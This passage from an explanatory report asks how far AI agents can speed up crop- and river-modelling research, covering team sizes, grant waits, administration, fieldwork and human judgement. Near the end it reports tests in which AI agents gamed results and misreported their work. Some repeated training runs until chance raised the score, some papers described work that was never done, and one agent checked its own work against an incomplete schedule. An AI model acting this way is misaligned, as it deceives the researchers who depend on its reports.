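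There was no detectable difference through December 2025. The estimate was 0.19 with a standard error of 0.26, which is opposite in direction to the prediction but well within the range of chance. Provisional data up to June 2026 also showed no difference. Nor was there one in the number of papers each leader posted per year, which could rise if a laboratory grew by running more projects with the same number of authors on each.

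The estimate is too uncertain to rule out a real effect in either direction. Author counts are also a rough measure of team size, because technicians often do the sampling without being listed as authors, and some authors contribute little.

The data also come from before most researchers used coding agents. Fourie cites an early 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in which 20% used such agents regularly, with most of the increase since late December 2025. A team formed after that is unlikely to have posted a preprint before the second half of 2026. The finding of no change is therefore a baseline for later comparison and is not evidence for or against the model.

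Fourie expects declines to begin around 2028, in algebra and theoretical computer science, and only if researchers in those disciplines give AI almost all of the work that software can do. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100%, about half of the simulations show no decline.

### Do researchers who use AI work in larger or smaller teams?

Findings from other studies differ on whether AI use is associated with larger teams. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, examined proposals to a large international funding agency and found that projects planning to use AI had larger teams, covered more tasks and spent a larger share of their budget on people. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that published papers that used AI had 1.33 (19%) fewer authors, with 31%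 fewer junior scientists and 11% fewer established ones. In a matched sample of papers in PLoS journals, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, found an average of 5.81 authors on papers whose writing resembled AI's and 6.07 on the others.

These studies measure different things, since a proposal lists the people a leader hopes to pay and a paper lists its authors. Writing that resembles AI's is also weak evidence of who did the coding. A laboratory may grow even as its papers have fewer authors, for example if it publishes three papers with five authors each instead of one with six.

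*AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing economics working papers by the same researcher. Researchers thanked 0.55 more research assistants by name in papers that disclosed AI use, compared with an average of 0.83 in papers without a disclosure. The increase came entirely from papers that used AI for research work such as coding and data preparation, not from those that used it only for writing. Papers that disclosed AI use were also about a tenth longer, mostly because of longer appendices.

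This fits the idea that researchers do bigger studies when the work is easier to carry out. But an ambitious project may need both more assistants and more AI, and the acknowledgements do not record hours worked. Most of the variation in disclosure also comes from a few series of working papers.

The PLOS ONE study is the closest evidence for environmental and agricultural research. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of a team's members who took part in writing fell by 2.7 percentage points, and the share who worked on ideas fell by 2.6. Each drop is about a quarter of a person in a team of ten. The share who worked on data and code was about the same in both years. For writing, Bianchini and Coroama found a clear break from the earlier trend in environmental science, but no statistically significant break in agricultural and biological sciences. Nearly all the change came from teams that had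 not published together before with exactly the same members. Teams with an established division of labour barely changed, and the same may be true of groups that have run the same crop model together for years.

None of these studies supports the idea that one researcher with agents can replace a group. The support for it comes from models and single cases. Liang writes that five engineers with the best agents can match fifty without them. The formula above gives a similar result, with the five needing 107.5 units of time and the fifty 125. By the same formula, one person with agents would match ten without, but this follows from the assumption that AI leaves a tenth of the work for people. In mathematics, single researchers working with AI have proved results that would once have needed collaborators, and one engineer supervised the translation of Bun.

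A river-modelling study that uses existing records could probably be done the same way, as long as one person can check all its claims. The Nebraska wheat study could not, because people had to cut and dry the plants.

A researcher who works alone with agents also trains nobody. Fourie describes an argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo that on-the-job training continues only while a junior's work is worth more than the time it takes to supervise. A student calibrating a river model for the first time needs weeks of help, and a leader who can give the job to an agent may decide not to take on the student. The group would then have fewer people who can tell when a calibration has changed the wrong parameter. In economics, the acknowledgements in working papers from universities and other institutions do not yet show a drop in assistants. The share of papers that thanked an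 assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026, while the share that disclosed AI use rose from zero to about one in six. It is unclear from the acknowledgements whether those assistants still learned to build an analysis or mostly checked one that AI had written.

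## Funding, hiring, permits and administration

A laboratory that takes on more projects has to win a grant for each one, and the maize project's 48 months do not include the wait for the funder's decision.

### Waiting for a decision

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) took an average of 6.49 months to decide on a funding proposal in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 5.87 months in 2024 and above its target of six months. These figures come from NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*, with time counted from the day NSF receives a complete proposal to the day it notifies the applicant.

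By 2031, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's national research funder, wants to decide within 90 days on proposals whose topics the applicants choose. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) described this as halving the current time, so a decision now takes about 180 days. The European Research Council (ERC) closed its latest call for early-career researchers on 14 October 2026 and expects to award the grants in summer 2027, eight months or more later.

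Blekhman's opinion piece *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives a longer estimate for biomedicine, 12 to 18 months from grant submission to award, but cites no source.

Applicants spend most of the funding process waiting. An ERC panel discusses its proposals in a week-long meeting, and the rest of the time goes to finding reviewers, collecting their reports and preparing for the meeting. NSF has trouble recruiting reviewers in small fields, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of US biology societies. Few people can judge a proposal on nitrogen routines in crop models, and some of them will have worked with the applicants.

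If the maize team waits 6.5 months for its decision, the project takes 54.5 months from submission. Making the technical work ten times faster cuts that to 41.9 months, a speed-up of 1.30×, compared with 1.36× if the wait is not counted.

A rejection causes a much longer delay. If the funder has one deadline a year, each rejection adds 12 months, almost as much as the 12.6 months that AI saves on the technical work. A team that has a one-in-four chance each year and keeps applying until it succeeds will be rejected three times on average. Most teams would apply to other funders in the meantime, or give up.

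Researchers sometimes have no open funding call to apply to. When UKRI reorganised its spending in 2026, it paused several large schemes and delayed the opening of another by about eight weeks, according to the University of Cambridge's *UKRI overhauls funding model*.

### From the award to the first measurement

The maize team has to wait for the award before hiring a technician and perhaps a modeller, because a university will usually not advertise a post until the money is certain. Official hiring figures cover government agencies better than universities. NSF took 123 days on average to hire its own staff in 2025 and wants to cut this to 80. Universities don't have to follow federal hiring rules, but few people have experience with APSIM, and a foreign recruit may also need a visa. Blekhman writes that visa and immigration delays can last months to years.

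If a second university analyses the soil samples, the two universities need a contract called a subaward. A company that holds farm records will want an agreement on who may see them. Both kinds of agreement take so long to negotiate that the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US federal agencies and universities working to reduce research paperwork, has written templates for them. The team must also order its drainage samplers and get the landowner's permission to bury them before the maize is planted.

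Some projects also need ethics approval. A survey of farmers about their fertiliser use normally needs it because it collects information from people, while studies that use only soil, weather and river data are normally exempt. A team modelling methane from grazing cattle may need approval from an animal-care committee if it runs its own trial. Hebenstreit and colleagues, writing about biomedicine, cite average approval times of 50 to 138 days. Approval for a farmer survey may be quicker because the survey carries less risk than a drug trial.

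| Step | Elapsed time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Funding decision, US | 6.5 months | NSF average, 2025 |
| Funding decision, UK | about 6 months | implied by UKRI's plan to halve it to 90 days |
| Hiring | 4 months | NSF's own staff, 2025 |
| Ethics approval | 1.6 to 4.5 months | averages cited by Hebenstreit and colleagues |
| Data agreements | "many months" | Blekhman's estimate, biomedicine |
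| Visas | months to years | Blekhman's estimate, biomedicine |

The steps after the decision can overlap, so the total time depends mainly on the slowest one. If the maize team starts hiring, arranging contracts and applying for ethics approval in the first week, six months is enough for all three unless there is a serious problem with a visa or a contract.

Approvals and permits take researchers little working time. Researchers surveyed by Hebenstreit and colleagues ranked them among the least time-consuming parts of their projects. But an application that takes a week to write can still hold up a survey for four months.

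### Why a delay costs either nothing or a year

Maize has to be sown in spring, so a faster funding decision may not bring sowing forward by the same amount of time. Suppose the team is ready six months after a positive decision and can sow only in April. The table compares a funder that decides in six months with one that decides in three.

| Proposal submitted | Months to first sowing, six-month decision | Months to first sowing, three-month decision |
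|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 13 | 13 |
| 1 June | 22 | 10 |
| 1 September | 19 | 19 |
| 1 December | 16 | 16 |

The faster funder saves a year for teams that apply between April and June and no time for other teams. If proposals arrive evenly through the year, the average saving is three months.

The same applies to hiring and permits, which take six months. Halving that time ends the maize project three months sooner only if the grant can start in January. If the grant starts in October, a team that is ready by January still has to wait until April to sow, while a team that is two months late misses the season and loses a year. Faster administration therefore mainly helps a field project avoid missing its sowing date. A river-modelling project that uses existing records has no sowing date, so it gains from every week saved.

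### How much research time goes on administration

The Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP) has surveyed the leaders of federally funded research projects in the US three times. In the latest survey, from 2018, they reported spending 44.3% of their research time on administrative requirements, or about 12 hours a week, up from about 42% in the two earlier surveys (Masucci, 2025, *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP*).

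This is the share of the time spent on federally funded research that goes on meeting requirements. It is not a share of the whole working week. If 12 hours are 44.3% of the total, the total is about 27 hours, and teaching and other duties come on top. "Requirements" also covers more than form-filling. Schneider, Ness and colleagues (2014), in *2012 Faculty Workload Survey*, broke the time down as follows:

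| Activity | Share of federal research time, 2012 |
|---|---|
| Active research | 57.7% |
| Writing proposals | 15.4% |
| Administration after the award | 13.6% |
| Writing progress and final reports | 7.6% |
| Administration before the award | 5.7% |

The respondents estimated these shares themselves, and only 26% of the people contacted replied. Researchers who resent paperwork may have been more likely to reply. On the other hand, the survey covered only researchers with an active federal grant, so it missed people whose applications had all failed.

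The share also rises with the number of requirements a project has to meet. Leaders who dealt only with budgets, staff and records of working hours lost 40% of their research time. Those with one more set of requirements, such as contracts with partners or rules on research with people, lost 43%, and those with several more lost 46%. The maize project would be in the 40% group if one university did all the work, and in the 43% group if the university had a partner.

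Respondents thought that good administrative help could cut the share of their research time spent on administrative requirements from 42% to about 31%. That would free roughly four hours a week and increase their time for active research by about a fifth. Removing every requirement, including proposals, would make that time 1.7 times as large.

These savings in the leader's working time shorten a project only if part of it is waiting for the leader. That is more likely in a team that uses AI agents, because the agents' results often wait for the leader to check them.

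### What AI does in research offices

Universities employ research administrators to check proposals, negotiate contracts and monitor how grants are spent. Ithaka S+R, a non-profit that studies higher education, helped run two workshops in late 2025 on how research offices use AI. The 63 participants came from 26 US institutions, many of them universities with small research offices.

Participants most often used AI to flag items that need a person's attention. Some used it to find grant proposals that would need ethics approval or new laboratory space. Others used it to find problematic clauses in contracts or spending that might break a funder's rules. The University of California San Diego had automated the markup of confidentiality agreements, which cut drafting time by about 70%.

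Ithaka S+R found that such AI checks "may or may not make work more efficient", because in the cases participants described, staff still read every line and used the AI as an extra safeguard. Many participants did not trust current tools with work where a mistake can break the law. They also worried about exposing a partner's secrets by sharing contracts with outside companies.

The 70% refers to working time, and the effect on elapsed time may be tiny. If a confidentiality agreement takes three hours to draft and then spends three weeks with the other side's lawyers, cutting 70% of the drafting time saves about two hours out of three weeks. A project leader who uses AI to write an ethics application in a morning saves most of a week of work, but the committee still meets on the same day.

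AI can shorten a queue by speeding up the office people are waiting for. A contracts officer who is busy 90% of the time, like the specialist in the earlier example, would be busy 72% of the time if AI cut the time per contract by a fifth. By the same queueing formula, the wait would fall by more than three quarters. This happens only if the officer spends less time on each contract, which may not be the case if the officer still reads every line.

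Faster drafting by applicants lengthens waits if it brings in more applications. If a contracts officer is busy 90% of the time, 10% more contracts would raise that to 99% and make the average wait eleven times as long. A real office would hire help or turn work away before waits grew that long.

### Whether AI-written applications have lengthened the queues

Funders face this problem on a larger scale. Four in five applicants to Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds business innovation, now use generative AI to prepare their bids, according to the Innovation and Research Caucus's *Rebuilding the Assessment System*. Producing a plausible application now takes much less work, but assessing one takes as much as before.

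The latest European Research Council (ERC) call for Starting Grants, which give early-career researchers up to about €1.5 million over five years, drew 7,710 proposals, 60.4% more than the year before (The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*). Mari Moora, a vice-rector at the University of Tartu who has served on an ERC panel, said AI was a major factor. Moora described reviewing far more proposals than before that seemed largely AI-written, and called them dull and unoriginal (ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*).

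A change in eligibility could also explain much of the rise. Researchers could previously apply from two to seven years after their doctorate, but for this call the ERC accepted them from graduation until ten years afterwards. Doubling the window from five years to ten could by itself produce an increase of 60%.

But wider eligibility can't explain the increases for other grants. Applications for the ERC's Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026, and those for its Synergy Grants, which go to small groups of leading researchers, rose by 34% in 2026 alone. A European Commission spokesperson thought AI writing tools might explain part of the growth in proposals across the EU's research programme, but also pointed to cuts in national research budgets, according to Digi24's *Sistemul de reclamații al UE, sub presiunea inteligenței artificiale*, which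 cited Politico. AI has probably added to the number of applications, but nobody has measured by how much.

More applications have not clearly made the wait for a funding decision longer. The European Research Council (ERC) judges all the proposals in a call together, so applicants hear at about the same time however many apply. But when more people apply, each proposal gets less attention. The ERC's president, Maria Leptin, wrote in April 2026 that panels that used to discuss 50 to 150 proposals in a week now had more than 250, according to Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*. In a 40-hour week, that leaves less than 10 minutes for each proposal, compared with 16 minutes when there were 150.

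The chance of success falls too. The ERC funded 421 of about 4,800 proposals in the previous round, or 8.8%. This time it can fund about 373, or 4.8% of proposals. The smaller budget explains only part of the drop, since the rate would still have been only 5.5% with 421 grants. Moora thinks that a good idea in a well-written proposal has about the same chance as before. If so, the extra proposals mostly add to the reviewers' work.

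Failed applications also take up researchers' time. Suppose an application takes a month to write. Researchers then spent about 10 months on failed applications for each grant awarded in the previous round, and will have spent nearly 20 in this one. The 7,300 rejections expected in this round would represent about 600 years of work. If AI now does half of the writing, that falls to about 300 years, or about 10 months per grant, the same as in the previous round without AI.

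In the United States, the NSF's average wait grew by 19 days in 2025, but this is weak evidence about AI because agencies also lost staff. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) cites the shrinking federal workforce that manages research funding as a reason to simplify the rules.

### How funders responded in 2025 and 2026

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds US medical research, noticed investigators submitting large numbers of applications, some possibly written with AI (NIH, 2025). Since 25 September 2025, it has accepted at most six applications a year from each investigator and refused to consider any that AI has substantially developed. Its reviewers may not use AI for their critiques either (NIH's *Apply Responsibly*, 2025). AI can therefore do little to speed up the writing or reviewing of these proposals. The rule has also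 added paperwork at the University of California, San Francisco, where investigators now have to certify that their application is their own work (UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*).

NSF reduced the work of assessing proposals with rules that took effect on 15 December 2025. A proposal now needs two outside reviews instead of three, and a panel meeting is optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. With only two reviews, a single eccentric one makes up half of the outside evidence.

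To reduce demand, the ERC proposed making unsuccessful applicants wait longer before reapplying. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter arguing that this would penalise good proposals and early-career researchers. Within two weeks the ERC had dropped most of the plan, keeping the new limits only for Synergy Grants in 2027.

Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* lists eight measures that UKRI has been introducing since October 2026, including interviews for high-risk awards, early rejection by UKRI's own staff, and limits on how many bids a university may submit to popular calls. UWE Bristol describes a trend towards such limits, under which researchers may first have to win a competition inside their own university.

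UKRI plans to make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. The number of reviewers then grows with the number of applications. If each applicant reviews eight proposals, each proposal gets eight reviews whether the call attracts 100 applications or 1,000. UKRI's social science council and its biology council, which also covers agriculture, have already tried it. One risk is that applicants mark down their rivals.

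UKRI is more cautious about letting AI assess proposals. It will first run AI on old applications and compare the AI's conclusions with the panels' decisions. Close agreement would show that AI can reproduce panels' decisions, but not that the panels chose the best projects. To test that, UKRI would have to know how the rejected projects would have turned out.

### Whether institutions must change first

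CGIAR, the network of agricultural research centres, has argued that AI will not help much until institutions change. Jones-Garcia's *AI won't transform agricultural research on its own. Institutions must* cites a survey of about 500 CGIAR researchers that found strong interest in AI but limited use. Jones-Garcia attributes the limited use to a lack of training, clear rules on what is allowed, and data that are easy to find and share, and argues that adding new tools to old workflows changes little.

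Administrative work seems to be among the easiest to automate, because much of it is summarising, reformatting and checking text against written rules. Jones-Garcia partly agrees, and recommends AI for drafting reports, taking meeting notes and organising field documents.

The evidence supports the reply on working time. A project leader can already use AI to draft a progress report, without any reform. Southern Utah University, a small teaching-focused institution, has automated a report that flags risky spending, although its use of AI depends on a few individuals and has little formal oversight. Jones-Garcia also cites the poor returns that most organisations report from generative AI, but these are weak evidence about research institutes. The low use in the survey could partly be because the tools were still new when the researchers answered.

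New rules can take up the working time that AI saves on administration. The National Academies committee found that new requirements had largely offset earlier gains in efficiency. Of the US research regulations and policies adopted or substantially changed since 1991, 62% date from 2014 to 2024. A funder that knows AI can write a data-management plan in minutes may ask for a longer one, and someone still has to take responsibility for the commitments in it.

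Jones-Garcia's argument is strongest for elapsed time, because projects have to wait for committees, panels and contract offices. In Blekhman's example from drug research, a start-up called Capable announced a laboratory that goes from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the platform's six parts is the AI that designs the drugs. To avoid waiting, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

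An agricultural institute could do something similar with a field station. If it had permanent plots, permission to dig, a standing contract with a soil laboratory and a technician on its own payroll, the maize team could be ready two months after a funding decision instead of six. If the decision took six months, the team could submit its proposal by 1 August instead of 1 April and still sow the following April. The institute would have to pay for the plots and the technician between grants.

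## Judgement and hands-on work that people still do

Even at a field station with permanent plots, somebody has to decide how deep to bury the maize team's drainage samplers, and then bury them. People still do tasks like these for one or more of three reasons. AI may not be able to do the task well. It may be good enough but have no body, or no way to reach the place or person concerned. Or a person may have to be responsible for the result, because a rule requires it or because the people affected would not otherwise trust it.

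The calibration of CREST showed a limit of ability, since even the best AI agents sometimes changed the wrong parameter.

In the Nebraska wheat study, an AI agent could have chosen the best days to sample, but people had to cut the plants and carry them to the oven. AI can also lack access to information that people can get. Perhaps only the farmer knows whether a field got manure last autumn, and the farmer may tell a neighbour but not unfamiliar software.

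Responsibility matters when people act on a model's results. If a water authority uses the maize team's results to restrict fertiliser near its wells, farmers who lose yield will ask who vouches for the calculation, and the authority will want a named modeller who can defend it.

Some limits would remain even if an AI were as good as the best modeller in the world. It would change the right parameter, but someone would still have to cut the wheat for measurements, and the authority would still require a named person to take responsibility for the results.

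### Twelve scientists on their hands-on work

*Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who do hands-on science about where AI helps them, held at the laboratory bench where possible. The paper was presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. The participants worked in fields such as neuroscience, nuclear fusion, biochemistry, robotics and primate behaviour. None of them modelled crops or rivers, so the findings apply to modelling projects only by analogy.

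Most of their AI use took place at a desk. Eight of the 12 used it for programming and six for brainstorming about experiments. A few also found it useful during physical work. A primate researcher who builds equipment at remote sites asked ChatGPT by voice which tool and blade would cut acrylic glass. When a faulty graphics card nearly made a psychologist cancel a day of experiments, ChatGPT listed possible causes and workarounds.

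The most common objection was the harm a mistake could do. One neuroscientist spends about six months acquiring and training rats and three months building the devices to implant in their brains. The surgery takes eight hours or more, and an error can kill a trained rat. The neuroscientist therefore weighs the time AI saves against the time that would be lost to a wrong answer.

In the maize project, the same calculation involves a small saving and a large possible loss. Suppose an AI's instructions save the technician one hour, but a wrong instruction could ruin the season's samples and delay the project by a year, or 8,760 hours. If the technician would not have made that mistake alone, the advice shortens the project on average only if it ruins the samples less than once in 8,760 times. But an AI warning system that removes a 1% risk of losing the season saves 88 hours on average, or nearly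 four days.

The participants' wishes fit this second calculation. When asked to sketch an ideal assistant, they drew systems that keep records, track what is running in each room and warn of problems. One described a colleague who had left an incubator door open, which ended an experiment and set the work back by weeks. Most wanted the assistant to stay in the background, though several made an exception for serious errors.

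Some workplaces kept AI out altogether. A fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks because they could contaminate its materials. The primate researcher, who worked in gloves and sand, found a clipboard more practical than a phone, and the same might be true for a technician taking soil cores in the rain.

Participants also doubted that AI could match their tacit knowledge, the skills people have but struggle to put into words. A robotics student could not describe a robot's movements well enough for ChatGPT to diagnose a fault in the field. A neuroengineering company considered using AI to place fragile clumps of living tissue under a microscope but kept people on the job, partly because they cope better with small accidents such as a dropped pipette.

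Hou and colleagues did not test these beliefs about AI. Most participants were early in their careers, and by "AI" they mostly meant chatbots. A system that could watch the robot directly would reduce the robotics student's problem, but the fusion laboratory's ban would remain however capable the system was.

### Judgement in building a model

Modellers also rely on experience that they seldom write down. It matters most when they choose the question, simplify the model and decide which data to trust.

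A good research question has an answer somebody can use. Jones-Garcia, in *In the AI era, agricultural research needs better questions, not more tools*, warns that institutes often start from the data and technology they have and bring users in after the design is settled. Jones-Garcia thinks AI may make this worse because it rewards speed and novelty over understanding farmers. The article offers little evidence on this point. It cites a study in which only 16% of farmers thought they would benefit most from pooled farm data, but that is better evidence of distrust in data schemes than of badly chosen research questions.

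In the maize project, for example, applying fertiliser later might halve the simulated losses, but farmers may have no machine that can drive through tall maize in late June. If the team learns this in month 2, it can simulate earlier dates, but if it learns this only in month 45, the main result will be of little use. A water manager may also need something different from what the team assumed. If the legal limit on nitrate applies to every sample of well water, the manager cares about the worst week of the year, so a model that gets only the annual average right will not help.

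Jones-Garcia recommends surveys, interviews and workshops to find out what users need. AI can draft the questions and summarise the answers, but people still have to win farmers' trust and bring them together, probably in winter, when they have less fieldwork.

Simplifying the model means deciding which processes to leave out. Suppose the team's model does not simulate ammonia escaping into the air. It predicts a total loss of 50 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare with early fertiliser and 30 with late fertiliser, so waiting saves 20. Here is how the omission would affect that answer in two cases:

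| | Early fertiliser | Late fertiliser | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without ammonia | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Ammonia loss of 10 at both dates | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Ammonia loss of 2 early and 12 late | 52 | 42 | 10 |

A modeller can leave out even a large process if it affects all the scenarios equally. Leaving out ammonia therefore does no harm in the first case, even though the average loss is larger than in the second. In the second case, warm June soil releases more ammonia than cool spring soil, so leaving it out doubles the apparent benefit of waiting.

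An agent can list the processes described in the literature, write the missing code and run the model with and without it. But ammonia losses also depend on whether local farmers inject the fertiliser or spread it on the surface. Somebody has to go and ask them, so part of what looks like the agent's lack of ability is a lack of access to local information.

People also still have to decide which data to believe. Suppose that 90 millimetres of rain fall on a plot in May, 30 evaporate or pass through the plants, and the water stored in the soil increases by 20. If none runs off, the other 40 must have drained, yet the sampler below the roots caught only 8. A simple script can flag the mismatch, but the cause could be a leaking tube, water that flowed around the sampler, or a bad rain gauge. If the team believes the sampler, it will calibrate the model to a fifth of the real drainage and badly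 underestimate the nitrate that reaches the groundwater. The technician may remember that the soil around that sampler never settled properly, a detail nobody wrote down.

Some data are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. A fusion scientist told Hou and colleagues that experts have to judge whether a flaw is serious enough to repeat a measurement. The maize team cannot repeat a measurement from May, so it must decide whether to use the number, correct it or drop it.

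These decisions take little working time, but waiting for one person to make them can add a lot of elapsed time. If AI did all the technical work instantly but stopped for 20 decisions, one after another, and the project leader took two days to get to each one, the work would take 40 days, nearly all of the 1.4 months that a tenfold speed-up leaves.

### Sparse data

Agricultural field data are scarce, and Agrawal and colleagues argue that human judgement matters most where data are sparse. They define judgement as the ability to recognise what real or imagined situations would mean in practice and how good or bad they would be. This includes weighing conflicting aims, guessing at causes and drawing analogies.

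One argument is that AI's strength in science comes mostly from interpolation, filling in the gaps between known examples. With many examples, it can search a huge number of possibilities, as AlphaFold does to predict the shapes of proteins. With few examples, there is little to interpolate between, so a scientist has to reason from causes and similar cases.

Their model divides research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing a solution and testing it. Like the O-ring model, it multiplies the parts, which here are the productivity of each stage:

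research productivity = question × idea × design × testing

If AI makes design ten times as productive, the total output of ideas rises tenfold. The gain has no ceiling like the one in Amdahl's formula, because this model measures output and includes no fixed amount of time. But if the same team also becomes half as good at finding questions, the gain falls from tenfold to fivefold.

The maize team has only two seasons of measurements, but a language model can also draw analogies from published research on thousands of other fields. However, several versions of the maize model can fit two seasons equally well, so wrong answers can go undetected, and reading more papers does not solve this. AI's achievements in 2026 suggest that this second problem matters more than a lack of background knowledge.

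### Tests on open-ended research

The hardest tests of AI's research judgement come from AI research and the physical sciences. The projects in those tests needed only a computer, so limits of access did not affect the results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a way of training language models. It compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method, which seems to have copied earlier techniques, achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

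Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their logs show that they recognised this. The published method was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original, and Claude Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to rebuild it. So implementing a known idea was difficult too. The test covers a single problem, and Owen and Bye stress that a model from a year earlier would have done far worse.

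In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days, $3,000 of AI use and extra computing for each. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results as they would a conference submission, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, and its first ideas were close to the authors' own. It tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when they failed. Within ten hours it had abandoned its most ambitious aims, and it finished with more than half its budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. A second agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the papers.

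The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers is a very small sample. But the pattern suggests that a little human judgement could have helped a lot. A researcher who checked the work after ten hours could have told the agent to get better data and start again.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and listed what a good study would have to do. Nine AI models attempted all 15 studies, with access to the list and the internet and no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met every requirement, and 114 failed an integrity check, for example because the paper did not match its code or described work that the model had not done.

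| Model | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Share of the scientists' other conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 44% |

The team read the logs of 64 attempts and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments off its schedule. It then used the same schedule to check that everything had run, so the result was 41 out of 41 despite the omission.

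Every paper failed, but that verdict is harsh. The scientists' conditions for success included paperwork, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, and nearly every submission fell short on the paperwork. Nobody had done these studies before, so there is no human score for comparison. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, including its own. The differences between models are more informative than the fact that no paper passed. Astra met at least 90% of the conditions on four of its 15 papers.

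HydroMind is the nearest equivalent in modelling. Most of its agent's claims held up, but people had chosen the questions there too.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics shows what AI can do when a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

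Alpöge supplied the approach, which adapts a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. It replaces a step that fails for whole numbers with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Mint's *Who is Levent Alpöge?* quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument.

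The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is strong evidence against the idea that AI can't do deep research. Nobody had solved the problem in 167 years, so the AI had few examples to interpolate between. But it had a check that immediately rejected every invalid step, so it could try an argument, fail and try again without a person judging each attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

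Programs can check some parts of modelling. A translated model has to reproduce the old one's output, and water that enters a simulated field has to leave it or stay in the soil. But no program can certify that leaving ammonia out of the maize model was right. Researchers can test that choice in the field, but only once a year.

Lean cannot verify that a formal theorem is the one people care about, so mathematicians had to check that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. That took about a day for a problem whose statement had been agreed on since 1859. Farmers, modellers and water managers may need several meetings to agree on what "less nitrogen loss" should mean.

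### Why limits of ability may fall soon

Tests of AI's ability go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of software.

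AI may also be starting to contribute research ideas. Researchers who worked on the early training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Others still complained that agents lacked taste in research and produced sloppy work. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

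AI is also speeding up its own improvement. METR, which ran the trials of AI-assisted programmers, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own AI caused about 80% of the speed-up (80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). At that pace, a weakness that would once have lasted two years might last one. Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgement will stay hard for AI for ten years, which now looks long. A week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, forecasters still expected it to remain unproven until 2035.

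AI may improve more slowly at modelling than at mathematics and software, because agents learn fastest where they can test their answers. But within a few years, better AI could plausibly learn to choose the right parameter, spot a missing process and reject a weak result. A team planning a 48-month project today should not assume that the last stages will need as much human judgement as the first.

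### What better AI leaves unchanged

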